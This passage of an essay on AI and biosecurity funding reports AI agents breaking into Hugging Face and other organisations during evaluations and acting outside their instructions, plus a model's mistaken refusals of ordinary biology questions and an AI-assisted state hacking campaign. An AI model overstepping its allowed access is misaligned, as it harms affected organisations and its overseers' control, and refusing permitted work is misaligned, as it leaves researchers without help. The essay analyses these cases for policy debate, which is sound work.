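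The larger problem is that donors can't replace governments. They can pay for a neglected stockpile or a new detector, but they can't run a national health service. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Transformer, and reduced the capacity of the agencies that track disease and fund medical research. It has also scaled back some biodefence funding and left important posts empty, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by late summer is less than 3% of the $5.6 billion that the US government spent on civilian biosecurity in 2012.

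The attention to AI may still have helped public health, because officials who won't fund disease control for its own sake may fund it as a defence against AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, for example, argued for disease surveillance and vaccines alongside AI safeguards in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). OpenAI now sponsors developers of tools for pandemic preparedness.

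Safeguards on AI models can also hinder medicine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first refused many ordinary biology questions, Hindustan Times reported, and an update in August 2026 cut these mistaken refusals by about 85%. Moulange proposes giving vaccine developers and other defenders early access to new models, including versions without the usual restrictions. Strict safeguards would then hinder defenders less, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender.

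### Intrusions into computer systems

Most of the serious AI incidents that companies and investigators documented in 2026 were intrusions into computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

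Biology has no comparable record. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. A critic could reasonably ask why donors have a dedicated biology team but none for cyberattacks.

The absence of biological incidents is weak evidence about the size of the risk. In the Centre for the Governance of AI's earlier model of epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, the annual probability was 0.15% without AI's help and 1.0% with it. Three years without such an epidemic would be 99.6% likely at the lower rate and 97% likely at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible would therefore raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to about 50.6%.

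That argument would make any imagined catastrophe impossible to disprove, so it can't be the whole case for spending money on biology. Donors also need other evidence, such as past weapons programmes, blocked requests and trial results. This evidence exists for biology, but it is mixed. Hacking is much easier to study because, as Batalis says, there are huge numbers of successful and failed attacks.

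The July intrusions matter most as evidence about whether people can control AI agents. The agents acted outside their instructions, as people who fear AI takeover have long warned could happen. Coefficient Giving already gives far more to AI safety than to biosecurity, so the incidents support its existing priorities. They are also a reason to fund more work on cyber misuse, though that field is much less neglected.

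The two subjects also overlap. Moulange worries most about AI that can carry out many steps without supervision, because it would let people attempt projects they couldn't manage alone. He gave the example of a hacking campaign in which Claude did about 90% of the work. Anthropic linked the attackers to the Chinese state. The biological equivalent would be harder, because much of the work is physical.

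SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* draws a different lesson from the past year. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software, pushed hacking to the top of the American AI policy agenda, and governments were unprepared for it. SecureBio wants them to build the capacity to assess dangerous biological abilities before a similar surprise. SecureBio would presumably do some of that work, so it has an interest in the proposal. But the reasoning is sound, because companies can often repair software within days of an attack, while nobody can recall a virus once it has been released.

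Some people who fear AI takeover reject biological work because they expect a superhuman AI system to defeat any defence, so they see masks and DNA checks as pointless. Wiblin replied that AI abilities may grow gradually, in which case each extra defence would make an attack less promising for a system only somewhat ahead of its makers. Moulange added that even a superhuman system would have to get the DNA for a weapon from somewhere. If the pessimists are right, most other safety work would fail too, so their argument is hardly specific to biology.

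### Publicity and secrecy

Specialists who warn about AI-enabled biological weapons may also draw attackers' attention to them. In April 2026, several experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice about such weapons, and other outlets, including SFist, repeated the story. The coverage contained little that readers could use, but any would-be attackers who saw it learned that chatbots were worth asking.

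It is hard to know whether such stories create new attackers. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both pursued biological weapons long before chatbots, so publicity probably affects an attacker's choice of method more than his wish to kill. At present, that could save lives, because a man who gives up a plan to use guns or explosives and spends a year failing to make a pathogen in a home laboratory is less dangerous than he was. The effect would reverse once AI could reliably guide him through the laboratory work, and nobody could withdraw the earlier publicity.

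SecureBio and its partners handled the Virology Capabilities Test more carefully. They sent their results to the main AI companies months before publishing them, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI then promised virology safeguards for future versions of its Grok model, and OpenAI said it had added new protections. Private warnings may have been enough to get these changes, though the companies also knew the results would become public.

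Too little publicity can also be a problem. Moulange still meets security experts who haven't heard of the test and insist that the need for hands-on know-how will always stop attackers. He worries that they pass this outdated view on to officials. Direct briefings would reach those experts without exposing everyone else to another alarming story.

More seriously, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the case for the donors' priorities. Moulange says the best evidence on attempted attacks is classified. He pointed to Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, that classified records show a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Alstott also helped draft the rules on dangerous AI models in Biden's executive order, so the public has to trust the account of someone who had already acted on the evidence. Companies have the same difficulty. Anthropic has said that restrictions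 on information limit its understanding of who might attack and what they can already do.

Secrecy also encourages deference. A young researcher who can't see the most worrying threat models has to rely on senior people who can, and many of those people work for Coefficient Giving or receive its grants. If they have overestimated a danger, few others have the information to notice.

Moulange suggests using existing security clearances to decide which biodefence researchers get early access to AI models. Governments could use the same clearances to let independent reviewers see classified evidence. For unpublished threat models that aren't classified, a donor could hire a sceptic such as David Thorstad, have him sign a confidentiality agreement, and let him publish his verdict without the details.
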